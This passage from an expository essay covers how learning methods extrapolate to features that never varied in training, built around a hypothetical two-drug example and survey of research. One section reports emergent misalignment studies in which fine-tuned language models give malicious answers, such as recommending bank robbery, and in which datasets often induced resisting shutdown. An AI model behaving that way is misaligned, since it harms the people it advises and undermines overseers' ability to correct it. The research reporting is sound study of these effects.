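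Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. At each step, the program works out how fast the loss (a measure of the prediction error) would change if a weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one patient with loss L, the chain rule gives this rate of change for the weight on the second drug:

∂L/∂w_j2 = (∂L/∂N) · u_j · φ′(z_j) · x2

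The last factor, x2, is 0 for every training patient, so the whole product is 0, whatever the labels and the other weights are. Each step therefore subtracts nothing from w_j2, which keeps its random starting value however long training runs. Adding layers would change the other factors, but x2 would still be one of them, so the product would still be 0.

The linear model fall = w1·x1 + w2·x2 shows the effect most simply. Training finds w1 = 10 but leaves w2 at its starting value, because x2 is 0 for every training patient. If w2 started at 0.7, the prediction for a standard dose of both drugs is 10.7, and a different random seed would give a different prediction. The unit of x2 also affects the prediction. If a full dose of the second drug is 100 mg and the clerk recorded it in milligrams, the column is still all zeros and training goes exactly as before, but the new patient now has x2 =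 100 and the prediction is 80.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study what these leftover weights do in a network with many unseen directions. Their training inputs have d features but lie in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ directions in which nothing varied. If k of the network's m neurons are active for some input, the slope of the output along the unseen directions is, with high probability, at least

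√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and half the directions unseen, the slope is about 0.35. If the slope stayed the same along the way, a step of length 3 could change the output by about 1. That step is small compared with an image of 784 pixels, each with a brightness around 1, which has length 28. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, when there are far more unseen directions than neurons, a single direction can flip the predicted class of any input in the subspace, with a step whose size depends on the input. This guarantee is very weak for one unseen feature, because the probability that it holds is only guaranteed to be at least 6%. However, the derivation above already shows that a single unseen feature's weight is random.

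A penalty on the size of the weights changes the outcome. Developers often add λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which adds λ·w to each weight's rate of change. For a weight that the data do not affect, this is the only term left, and each step of size η multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. After T steps,

w = (1 − ηλ)^T · (starting value)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the starting value of 0.7 shrinks to 0.26 after 10,000 steps and to 0.00003 after 100,000. So after long enough training, the second drug has almost no effect on the model's prediction, as in relation A. Starting from smaller random weights has a similar effect. In experiments by Melamed and colleagues, dividing the first layer's starting weights by a constant made networks more robust to perturbations along directions in which the training data did not vary, but made almost no difference along other directions.

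The penalty would have removed the weight just as thoroughly if B were true, so the shrunken weight is not evidence that the drug does nothing. Without a penalty, networks trained from different seeds give different predictions for the patient on both drugs, and an analyst who compares them may notice. The penalty removes this useful warning by making them all predict 10.

### When the constant is not zero

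Suppose instead that every study patient took a full dose of the second drug, so x2 = 1, and the labels follow fall = 15 + 10·x1. The second drug might cause the fall of 15, or patients might improve by that much with bed rest alone. A new patient takes only the first drug.

The linear model now needs a baseline b, and the training labels require only that w2·x2 + b = 15. The rate of change for w2 is no longer zero. It is x2 times the rate of change for b, because w2 enters every prediction multiplied by x2 and b enters multiplied by 1. Write c for the constant value of x2. If w2 and b both start at zero, w2 is c times b after every step, and they settle at

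b = 15/(1 + c²) and w2 = 15c/(1 + c²)

With c = 1, each is 7.5. Half of the 15 mmHg is attributed to the drug and half to the baseline, so the model predicts a fall of 10·x1 + 7.5 for the new patient. If the clerk recorded the dose in grams, c = 0.1 and the prediction is 10·x1 + 14.9. If the clerk used milligrams, c = 100 and the prediction is almost exactly 10·x1. The share attributed to the drug therefore ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the unit.

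A penalty that covers w2 and b equally gives the same split, apart from a little shrinkage. Many programs don't penalize the baseline b, so w2 goes to zero and b goes to 15, and the model predicts that stopping the second drug changes nothing. Subtracting the training average from the column beforehand turns all its training values into zeros, which brings back the earlier case.

In the combination tablet example, x1 = x2 for every patient, so training likewise changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays at its starting value. If both weights start at zero, both end at 5, and the model predicts a fall of 5 mmHg for a standard dose of the first drug alone.

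### Averaging over the weights

Bayesian methods seem better suited to the problem because they represent the uncertainty that remains after training. The analyst chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights, before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels under each setting of the weights, then rescales the result to give the *posterior*. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by the posterior.

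Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove what happens to a weight whose input is always zero. The weight does not affect any training prediction, so it does not appear in the likelihood. If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, then

posterior(w2, other weights) ∝ prior(w2) · prior(other weights) · likelihood(other weights)

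The data leave the factor for w2 unchanged, so the posterior for w2 equals its prior. Their example is the MNIST digits, where the pixels near the border, which they call "dead pixels", are black (zero) in every image. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights on dead pixels are drawn from the prior. If noise brightens the border of a test image, these weights multiply the noise and pass the result to the rest of the network.

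In a linear model this does little harm. If the prior for w2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the average prediction for a standard dose of both drugs is 10 mmHg, the same as with a penalty, but it has a 95% interval from about −10 to 30. The interval's width comes entirely from the prior, so it is only as reliable as the analyst's opinion about the drug. Still, the doctor can see from the interval that something is unknown.

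With ReLU neurons, the random weights also shift the average output. If a neuron's other inputs add up to 0, it outputs 0 in training, where the unseen feature is always 0. When the feature equals 1, the neuron's input is the feature's weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ReLU turns the negative half of the draws into 0 and leaves the positive half unchanged. The average output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, even though the prior on the weight is symmetric around 0.

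The loss of accuracy can be large in practice. Izmailov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used a filter to make images blocky in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the filter's strongest setting, the Bayesian average classified 44% of the images correctly. The single network with the highest posterior density, in effect the result of ordinary training with a weight penalty, got 69%. The Bayesian average had been more than 5 percentage points better on clean images, so a comparison on ordinary held-out data would have favoured the method that did worse on blocky ones.

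The filter that makes photographs blocky changes whole patches of the image, so it is not a pure case of an unseen feature. Izmailov and colleagues ran a more direct test on MNIST. They added noise to the test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, and then along the 50 in which they varied most. Noise in the low-variance directions badly hurt the Bayesian network but barely affected the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise in the high-variance directions. Sampled weights along the low-variance directions also closely matched the prior, as expected from the proof.

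Their remedy is a prior that allows large first-layer weights only in directions where the training inputs varied. This improved accuracy on most of the altered images, but it only makes the Bayesian network ignore features that did not vary in training, as the penalised network already did. That is right for these benchmarks because adding noise to a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label. For a second drug, it amounts to assuming A. If B were true, the network that did worse on CIFAR-10 would at least give an uncertain prediction, whereas the one that did better would give a confident prediction that was off by 15 mmHg.

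A later paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025), addresses the same problem. In the classical approach, an unusual test input does not change the posterior over the weights. The paper proposes a prior that depends on the new input, so that the model can become less certain when that input would be unlikely in training. This is a sensible way to produce a warning, but the amount by which the interval widens still depends on the prior, because no label provides evidence about how wide it should be.

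A decision tree, which sorts patients by yes-or-no questions about their features, cannot use a column that has the same value for everyone. A nearest-neighbour method copies the labels of the most similar patients, none of whom took the second drug. Both methods predict about 10 mmHg for the patient on both drugs. A Gaussian process assumes that patients with similar inputs have similar labels. A common version measures similarity by exp(−distance²/θ²), where the analyst or the software chooses the length θ. Far from the data, its prediction returns to a preset average, often zero. When that average is zero, moving this patient from x2 = 0 to x2 = 1 multiplies both their similarity to every training patient and the prediction by exp(−1/θ²). The prediction is 3.7 mmHg with θ = 1 and about 0.2 mmHg with θ = 0.5. The second value looks like relation C, although nothing in the table suggests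 that the second drug blocks the first.

| Method | Prediction for a standard dose of both drugs | What determined the second drug's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, plain gradient descent | 10.7 | a random starting weight of 0.7 |
| Linear model with a small weight penalty | about 10 | the penalty |
| Bayesian linear model | 10, give or take 20 | a prior with standard deviation 10 |
| Decision tree or nearest neighbour | about 10 | the method cannot use a constant column |
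| Gaussian process, θ = 1 | 3.7 | the chosen length θ and a preset average of zero |

### People do it too

People also extrapolate to inputs whose answers their examples don't determine, and they often agree on the answer. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) showed participants two horizontal bars of lengths x and y, each between 0 and 1, and asked them to set a third bar to the length they expected. The correct length followed one of five rules, and participants had to discover each by trial and error. The analysis covered 32 people, after excluding one who made no real attempt to learn.

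Each rule had 40 training examples, whose pairs (x, y) all lay on one straight line through the middle of the square of possible pairs. The two bars always varied together, like the two drugs in the combination tablet. Participants who missed by more than 0.04 saw the correct answer and had to match it before going on. After training, participants responded without feedback to new pairs, including a 6-by-6 grid that covered the whole square.

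The training examples could not determine the answers on that grid. For the rule |x − y|, they lay on a steep line, with y falling by about 2.4 for every unit that x rose. On that line, |x − y| equals 3.4·|x − 0.5|, up to rounding, so someone who used this second rule would look only at the first bar and still get every training example right. But at x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first rule gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

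Most participants still chose the intended rule. For each of the five rules, most people's answers on new pairs fitted that rule better than any alternative Lucas and colleagues tried. Some participants could state the rule in words, such as "the larger of the two values".

The same experiment included a version of each rule with both the rule and its training line rotated by 90 degrees. This rotation doesn't change the sequence of correct lengths along the line. In effect, the rotated rules replace one bar with the empty part of its frame, 1 − y.

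| Plain rule | Average error | Rotated rule | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.039 | 1 − y | 0.055 |
| average of x and y | 0.071 | average of x and 1 − y | 0.151 |
| x times y | 0.092 | x times 1 − y | 0.140 |
| absolute difference of x and y | 0.123 | absolute difference of x and 1 − y | 0.247 |
| larger of x and y | 0.046 | larger of x and 1 − y | 0.130 |

The error for the absolute difference doubled, from 0.123 to 0.247. Always setting the third bar to one half would give an average error of 0.25 over the square, so on the rotated rule people did about as well as if they had ignored both bars. Every row of the table except the first shows a statistically significant difference.

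If the labels had been enough for participants to find the plain rules, they should have found the rotated ones too, because the labels and the arrangement of the points were the same. But the plain rules are more natural to people, who often compare two lengths or pick the larger one but rarely compare one length with the empty space beside another. Participants succeeded when the experimenters had chosen a rule that people already favour. They were also less accurate on the training examples for most of the rotated rules, which explains part of the gap but not their success on the plain rules, where the labels also gave no information about most of the square.

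Lucas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by modelling. Their Gaussian process assigned a prior probability to each of several simple kinds of rule, including linear ones, products and maxima, and it reproduced most of the human answers. This gives hospitals a reason to be careful with expert consensus. Ten doctors who look at the same table and agree about the second drug may agree because they share a bias. Their agreement is evidence about the drug only if that bias comes from knowing about drugs.

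### Language models trained further on one topic

Developers first *pretrain* a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict an enormous body of text. They can then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller set of requests with the desired responses. If every request in that set concerns one topic, then topic is an unseen feature of the fine-tuning data, so the examples fit "respond like this on this topic" and "respond like this everywhere" equally well.

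In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that some models generalize far beyond the topic of their fine-tuning data. The experiment, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on these examples, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so neither further training on code nor the flawed code alone was enough to cause it.

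Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then produced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. In each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, then tested the trained models on 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the training topic. Training on incorrect answers led to broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time on 44 such questions, though it had very rarely done so before training. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about the same rate.

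Models can also shift in ways that aren't malicious. For example, models fine-tuned on outdated bird names start to answer as if they were living in the nineteenth century. In all these cases, the fine-tuning labels don't determine how the model behaves on other topics, so that behaviour must come from something else, probably pretraining. Pretraining text includes villains, satirists and Victorian naturalists, so it links many kinds of behaviour together. The model may fit the new examples more easily by becoming a little more like one of these characters than by learning an exception for one topic.

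Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on some of the model's pretraining data. A few of those features became more active in the misaligned models. The most influential one responded to pretraining passages in which morally dubious characters speak. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They got much the same result starting from a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect does not depend on safety training going wrong.

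This shows that the model reuses something it learned in pretraining, but changing the pretraining itself is a stronger test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions the documents did not cover, it fell from 40% to 6%. Invented documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate only from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered, and did not raise it on the others.

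So a model can take its behaviour from pretraining text in situations that later training does not cover. It is less clear whether that text also controls how broadly a model generalises from narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues report in an appendix that all four of their models became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured that spread in an artificial language where every task has two acceptable kinds of answer. They pretrained a small network on a mixture of both, trained it to give one kind, and then fine-tuned it to give the other kind on a single topic and task. On the easiest task, the new answers spread to other topics at a rate of 15% to 18%, however common they were in pretraining. On the hardest task, the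 rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the new answers' share of the pretraining data grew from 32.5% to 100%. This is direct evidence that pretraining affects the spread, at least for tasks the model has learned poorly. In real language models, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to a new topic (from medicine to sport, for example) than to a new task (from giving advice to summarising).

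The fine-tuning data still matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Different narrow datasets also produced different patterns of good and bad answers, which would not happen if the earlier model determined everything. The researchers then varied the learning schedule to look for a way of training that fit the examples equally well without the broad damage, and found no clear case.

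Variation in the missing feature seems to limit the spread. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each fine-tuning set was ordinary conversation and the other half was harmful advice on one topic. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18%. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad health advice, making a quarter of the advice bad was enough to cause some misalignment. The results probably differ because ordinary conversation includes labels for other topics, which good health advice does not. The two experiments used different models, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

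Reading the fine-tuning data is a poor way to predict the result. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to look through datasets and choose, from eight behaviours, one that training on each dataset would cause. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier language model was right in 86%. Some of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", a side effect of two thirds of the datasets, but in 57% of trials it also chose the behaviour the dataset was designed to cause, compared with 21% for the researchers.

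## Bounding the answer with assumptions about the relation

A learning program always fills the gap in the hospital's table by assuming something about the second drug, usually something nobody chose. The hospital can instead state an assumption its pharmacologists would defend and work out which answers for the new patient are possible under it. The result is often a range rather than a single number.

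The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since the late 1980s, in works such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) and *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). He first asks what the data imply with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time to show how much each one narrows the answer. Many analysts instead add assumptions until the data give a single answer. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it grow stronger.

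Missing outcomes are a simple case. Suppose a clinic knows the outcome for 80% of its patients, and 60% of those recovered. If none of the other patients recovered, the overall recovery rate is 48%, and if all of them did, it is 68%. The range is 20 percentage points wide, the same as the share of patients whose outcomes are missing. The hospital has no outcomes for patients on both drugs, so the same reasoning rules out only what is physically impossible. If nobody's pressure can rise or fall by more than 100 mmHg, the answer lies between −100 and 100 mmHg.

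### Sign, slope and additivity

Let f(x1, x2) be the fall in pressure at doses x1 and x2 of the two drugs. The hospital knows that f(1, 0) = 10 and wants to find f(1, 1).

Suppose first that pharmacologists know only the sign of the second drug's effect, for example that it never makes the fall smaller. As before, this puts f(1, 1) at 10 or more, but it sets no upper limit. That is enough for a doctor who needs to know whether the two drugs together lower the pressure by at least 8 mmHg, but not for one who is worried about the patient fainting. The sign must also hold for patients who already take the first drug. Under C, the second drug has no effect on its own and causes harm only in combination, so studying it alone would not reveal the sign of its effect in these patients.

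A limit on the slope bounds the answer on both sides. Suppose that each full dose of the second drug changes the fall by at most 5 mmHg in either direction. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) adds one full dose, so

10 − 5 ≤ f(1, 1) ≤ 10 + 5

and the answer is between 5 and 15. For c doses of the second drug and a slope limit of L, the range is 10 − L·c to 10 + L·c. It widens steadily with the dose, and at a double dose it already runs from 0 to 20. More study patients would make the 10 more precise but would not narrow the range around it. If the hospital must give a single number, the midpoint is the safest choice, because it can be wrong by at most 5 and any other prediction could be wrong by more.

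The hospital can ask how large L would have to be to change its decision, without defending one particular value. If only a fall of more than 30 mmHg is dangerous, the new patient is safe as long as the second drug adds no more than 20 mmHg per dose. Pharmacologists may find it much easier to judge whether that condition holds than to estimate the drug's exact effect.

*Additivity* is an assumption of another kind. It means that the two effects add up without any interaction, so fall = 10·x1 + h(x2), where h(0) = 0. This rules out C, but h(1) can still be any number, and so can the answer. What additivity does is make other information go further. If a patient on the second drug alone has a fall of 15, then h(1) = 15, and the hospital knows the effect of a full dose for every patient, whatever their dose of the first drug. In general,

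f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)

The formula is reliable only if the assumption holds. If C were true, the formula would give 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, but the correct answer would be 0.

To get a single answer from the existing table, the hospital needs an assumption that makes the new patient equivalent to patients it has already seen. For example, if the two drugs were interchangeable dose for dose, a standard dose of each would act like a double dose of the first, and the answer would be 20.

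| Assumption | Which of A, B and C remain | Fall for a standard dose of both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure changes by at most 100 mmHg | A, B, C | −100 to 100 |
| The second drug never reduces the fall | A, B | 10 or more |
| It changes the fall by at most 5 per dose | A | 5 to 15 |
| It never reduces the fall and adds at most 5 per dose | A | 10 to 15 |
| The two effects add up | A, B | any number |
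| The drugs are interchangeable | none | 20 |

### Borrowing slopes from the data

The limit of 5 mmHg came from pharmacologists, but an analyst might prefer to take it from the data. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a way to do this by assuming that the relation is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. For each direction in the input space, they assume that the slope outside the support stays between the smallest and largest slopes in that direction within the support.

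Suppose the first drug's dose curve were slightly bent, with slopes between 8 and 12 mmHg per dose, and showed a fall of 20 mmHg at a double dose. A patient on five times the standard dose takes three doses more than that, so the fall would be between 20 + 3·8 = 44 and 20 + 3·12 = 56 mmHg. With several features, the method computes such limits from every training point and keeps the tightest. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the final range has the smallest worst-case squared error under their assumption.

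Pfister and Bühlmann tested the method on two real datasets, predicting the leaf mass of trees from the area of their crowns and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from measurements such as length. They sorted each dataset by crown area or length, cut it into eight blocks and held out one block at a time. Standard 80% prediction intervals contained too few of the correct labels in some blocks. Intervals widened by the slope limits avoided this, although they were often wider than necessary. The results are encouraging for these two datasets, but Pfister and Bühlmann call the condition "uncheckable". In the hospital's data the slope is exactly 10 everywhere, so both limits at five times the dose equal 50, which is wrong if the drug's effect levels off after a double dose.

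The method fails for the patient on both drugs because it needs the steepest slope in the direction of the second drug, which the data don't provide. Measuring any slope in that direction takes readings at two different values of x2, and the table has only one value. For patients on a standard dose of the first drug, the slope at x2 = 0 is 0 under A, 15 under B and −10 under C, and all three relations fit the table.

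The assumption still excludes some relations. In the direction of the first drug, every slope in the table is 10, so the slope must be 10 at every dose of the second drug too. That rules out C, where the first drug stops working in patients who take a full dose of the second. Applying the same condition to the second drug leaves

fall = 10·x1 + b·x2

where b can be any number. For this table, then, the assumption gives additivity and a straight line, but the answer for the new patient is 10 + b and could be anything.

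Software could hide this. Pfister and Bühlmann estimate each slope by fitting a small polynomial to nearby points, using the differences between the points in the chosen direction. All the differences in x2 are 0, so every slope fits equally well. A program that breaks ties by picking the smallest slope would return a slope of 0 and set both limits to 10. Pfister and Bühlmann measure how much a prediction extrapolates by the gap between the limits, which here would be 0, as if the hospital had already treated patients like this one. Their guarantee for the estimated limits does not cover this case because it requires the slope estimates to approach the true slopes as data accumulate. They also say that for categorical features, such as whether a patient takes a drug at all, the method works only if new cases stay within the categories seen in training.

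### Analytic functions

Rather than limit the function's slope, one could instead assume that the function is *analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals a power series, an endless sum like a₀ + a₁·x + a₂·x² + … Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are analytic. If two analytic functions of one variable agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. This rules out the smooth bump used in the earlier proof that data on a thin set leave the answer open. That bump changed one prediction without changing any training prediction, but it cannot be analytic because it is zero over a long stretch without being zero everywhere.

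If the fall is an analytic function of the first drug's dose, exact readings between 0 and 2 determine it at 5. They don't determine the second drug's effect, because x2 is itself an analytic function and is zero for every training patient. Adding 15·x2 to relation A gives relation B. Both are analytic and agree along the whole line x2 = 0, but they differ by 15 for the new patient. Two analytic functions of two variables must agree everywhere if they agree on a patch with some area, but the training patients all lie on a line, which has no area.

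The same trick works whenever the training inputs lie on a line or a pair of lines:

| Doses in the training data | An analytic function that is zero on all of them | Its value for a new patient |
|---|---|---|
| First drug only | x2 | 1 for a standard dose of both |
| Equal doses in one tablet | x1 − x2 | 1 for the first drug alone |
| One drug or the other, never both | x1·x2 | 1 for a standard dose of both |
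| Every pair of doses from 0 to 2 | only the zero function | 0 |

In the first three rows, the hospital can add any multiple of the function to its relation without changing the fit. The assumption settles the answer only in the last row, and only if the readings are exact. The sine curve and the ninth-degree polynomial from the cross-validation experiment are both analytic. They are almost identical inside the training range but hundreds of units apart outside it, so a little noise in the readings is enough to make it impossible to tell which curve is correct.

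Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, show when an analyst can overcome this difficulty. They study *holomorphic* functions, the counterpart of analytic functions for complex numbers, and limit their size as well as their roughness. In their setting every feature varies independently between −1 and 1 in training, and the model must predict inside a larger box. They prove that, apart from noise, the error in the larger box shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, provided that the function is smooth enough for the distance. Suppose every feature may go as far as ω in either direction and the error should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. The main condition is then

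(ζ³ − 1)·B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here B is the function's roughness summed over all features, and ε is an allowance that comes with the class of functions. The first factor is about 2.8 when extrapolating 10% past the training range (ω = 1.1) and about 51 when extrapolating twice as far as the training range (ω = 2), so the function has to be some 18 times smoother in the second case. If the function is much smoother in some features than in others, the model can extrapolate further in the smooth ones.

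This result covers values beyond the observed range, the mildest of the five situations. It measures distance relative to each feature's training range, which is zero for a constant feature.

### Learning from the scatter

Engression, a method Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2023, uses information that ordinary regression loses by averaging. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026), which extends engression to angles such as wind directions, describes engression's guarantee as resting on mild monotonicity assumptions. The guarantee also depends on where the noise enters.

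Suppose the amount of the first drug that reaches a patient's blood varies around the recorded dose. Then fall = g(x1 + η), where η is random and g is an unknown increasing function. Some patients with a recorded double dose absorb more than a double dose. If the 90th percentile of η is 0.4, the 90th percentile of falls among all patients with a recorded double dose is g(2.4), because g preserves the order of the absorbed amounts. The readings therefore contain information about doses higher than any in the table. Engression can estimate g and the distribution of η together by comparing the whole distribution of readings at different doses.

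This works only if the noise is added to the dose before g is applied. If the scatter comes from an inaccurate pressure cuff, the highest readings at a double dose are not evidence about larger doses. Like the result on holomorphic functions, engression covers values beyond the observed range. With a second drug, the model becomes fall = g(x1 + b·x2 + η), but b drops out when x2 is 0 for every patient, so the data cannot determine it.

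Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, extend the idea to new combinations of familiar values. Their method tries to learn how two drugs interact from patients on one drug or the other, but never both. Because the product x1·x2 is zero for all of these patients, the method cannot learn the interaction from the data alone. It therefore assumes that any interaction passes through the same function as the noise.

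A response might have a median of 1 with neither drug and 2 with a full dose of either. The median with both drugs is then 3 if the effects add, or 4 if each drug doubles the response. The single-drug medians fit both accounts, but the spread can differ. If the drugs multiply the response, they also multiply the noise within it, so readings from patients on one drug are twice as spread out as readings from untreated patients. If the effects add and the measurement noise is ordinary, the spread stays the same. Šola and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the single-drug distributions determine the response to every combination within the observed doses.

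Those assumptions are strict. Each interaction must follow a certain kind of function built from exponentials. Polynomials don't qualify, so the theorem doesn't cover Relation C, which includes the product of the two doses. The scatter might also grow with the dose for a reason unrelated to interactions, and single-drug data could not distinguish the two causes. Šola and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network software does not enforce all the conditions of the proof.

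They tested the method on two collections of cancer-drug experiments, training on single drugs and predicting the survival of cells exposed to combinations. The first collection, from O'Neil and colleagues, had 11,856 single-drug measurements of 38 drugs and 358,560 measurements of combinations. The method's mean squared error was 1.045, compared with 1.675 for a neural network that assumed additivity and 2.519 for an ordinary neural network. In the second collection, ALMANAC, which had 101 drugs and over two million combination measurements, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.731 against the method's 0.820. An error of 1 equals the variance of the training labels, so even the best predictions were rough. The assumption about interactions seems to have helped in the first collection and hurt in the second, and the researchers could not have predicted this from the single-drug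 data.

The method also needs each drug to have varied on its own. The data contain no average effect or scatter to learn from for a drug that nobody took.

### A periodic assumption, true and false

Aguilar and colleagues show how much an assumption can matter. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on noise-free values of sin x for x between −π and π, and tested it for x between π and 3π. One version received x, and another received the pair (sin x, cos x), which amounts to assuming that the relation repeats every 2π. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct values.

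| Inputs to the network | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%, so the first network did worse than that outside its training range. The second had an easier task because each pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and training had already covered the parts of the circle where the test points fall. The periodic inputs thus turned extrapolation into interpolation. They did the same for TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, whose error fell from 226.2% to 0.1% without any change to its weights.

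To test the case where the relation is not periodic, Aguilar and colleagues compared the same predictions with the ninth-degree polynomial, which differs from the sine curve by at most about 1% inside the training range. Outside the range, the polynomial climbs to several hundred, while the periodic network's predictions stay between about −1 and 1. Its error is therefore 99.8%, about the same as predicting zero everywhere. The network that received x does no better, with an error of 100.6%. The false periodic assumption thus barely affected accuracy inside the training range but made the predictions outside it useless, and the analyst could not have detected this from the original data.

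An assumption that is right for only some of the features can be worse than none. In another experiment, the correct relation was periodic in four inputs that acted together. The typical error outside the range was 0.353 without periodic versions of these inputs, and between 0.503 and 0.599 with periodic versions of only some of them.

In the sine experiment, x varied during training, so this is again a value beyond the observed range. If a feature is constant, its sine and cosine are constant too, so adding them to the table usually doesn't help. The exception is when the new value differs from the old one by a full period. If every training example had a compass bearing of 0° and the new one has 360°, assuming periodicity gives the right answer because both bearings are the same direction.

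### Preparing for the worst case

The approaches so far are meant to identify which answers are possible. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) ask which model to use when several relations remain possible and the inputs may shift in a direction not seen in training.

They consider a linear relation and training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Differences in the average inputs between environments help separate a feature's real effect from a misleading association. For example, if doctors tend to give the second drug to sicker patients, it may seem less effective than it is among one hospital's patients. Comparing that hospital with another that gives the drug more often for unrelated reasons helps correct the mistake. But if all the hospitals use the drug at the same rate, the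 data do not determine its true coefficient.

An ordinary robust method picks the model whose error is smallest under the worst shift it expects, given one true relation. Kostin and colleagues add a second worst case, over every relation that fits the training environments equally well. They call the result the *worst-case robust risk*. Without further assumptions it can be infinite, because the unknown coefficients can be as large as one likes. So they limit the overall size C of the true coefficients, where size is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the known coefficient is 10 and C is 11.2, the unknown part K can be at most √(11.2² − 10²), or about 5. The risk is then

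γ′·(K + |w|)² + (the risk from familiar shifts) + (the risk without any shift)

where γ′ is the strength of the new shifts (roughly, their squared length) and w is the model's own coefficient in the new direction. The first term is smallest when w = 0. If the new shifts are strong enough, the best model ignores the new direction completely, which Kostin and colleagues describe as "abstaining". If they are weak, the model does better to keep using part of the association it found in training, since that association still improves its predictions for ordinary patients.

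Abstaining here means setting the second drug's coefficient to zero. The hospital still makes a prediction, which is 10, the same as relation A's. Choosing zero also depends on treating positive and negative effects alike. If pharmacologists expected the second drug to add between 5 and 15 mmHg per dose, the safest coefficient would be 10 and the prediction would be 20.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells, using the 28 of the dataset's 622 genes that were active in unaltered cells. They predicted each gene's activity from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined unaltered cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been switched off. Each target gene had three training sets, and each training set was paired with four test sets, making 12 configurations per gene and 336 in all. The test sets differed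 in their share of cells with a different input gene switched off, a shift in a direction absent from training.

When the test data included no shifts in new directions, two existing robust methods, anchor regression and DRIG, did best, as expected, because they protect against stronger versions of shifts seen in training. Once the test data included some new directions, both did worse than ordinary least squares, which is not designed for robustness. The model that minimised the worst-case robust risk did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of new directions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose sharply.

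The method assumes a linear relation, and real gene activity is unlikely to be exactly linear, so these results are better than the theory alone guarantees. But all three input genes varied naturally from cell to cell, even when no experiment had switched them off, so the training data contained some association for each gene, and the model could give it more or less weight. The data contain no such association for the hospital's second drug, so the worst-case error depends entirely on the limit the analyst chose for K.

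## Indirect evidence about the feature without new labels

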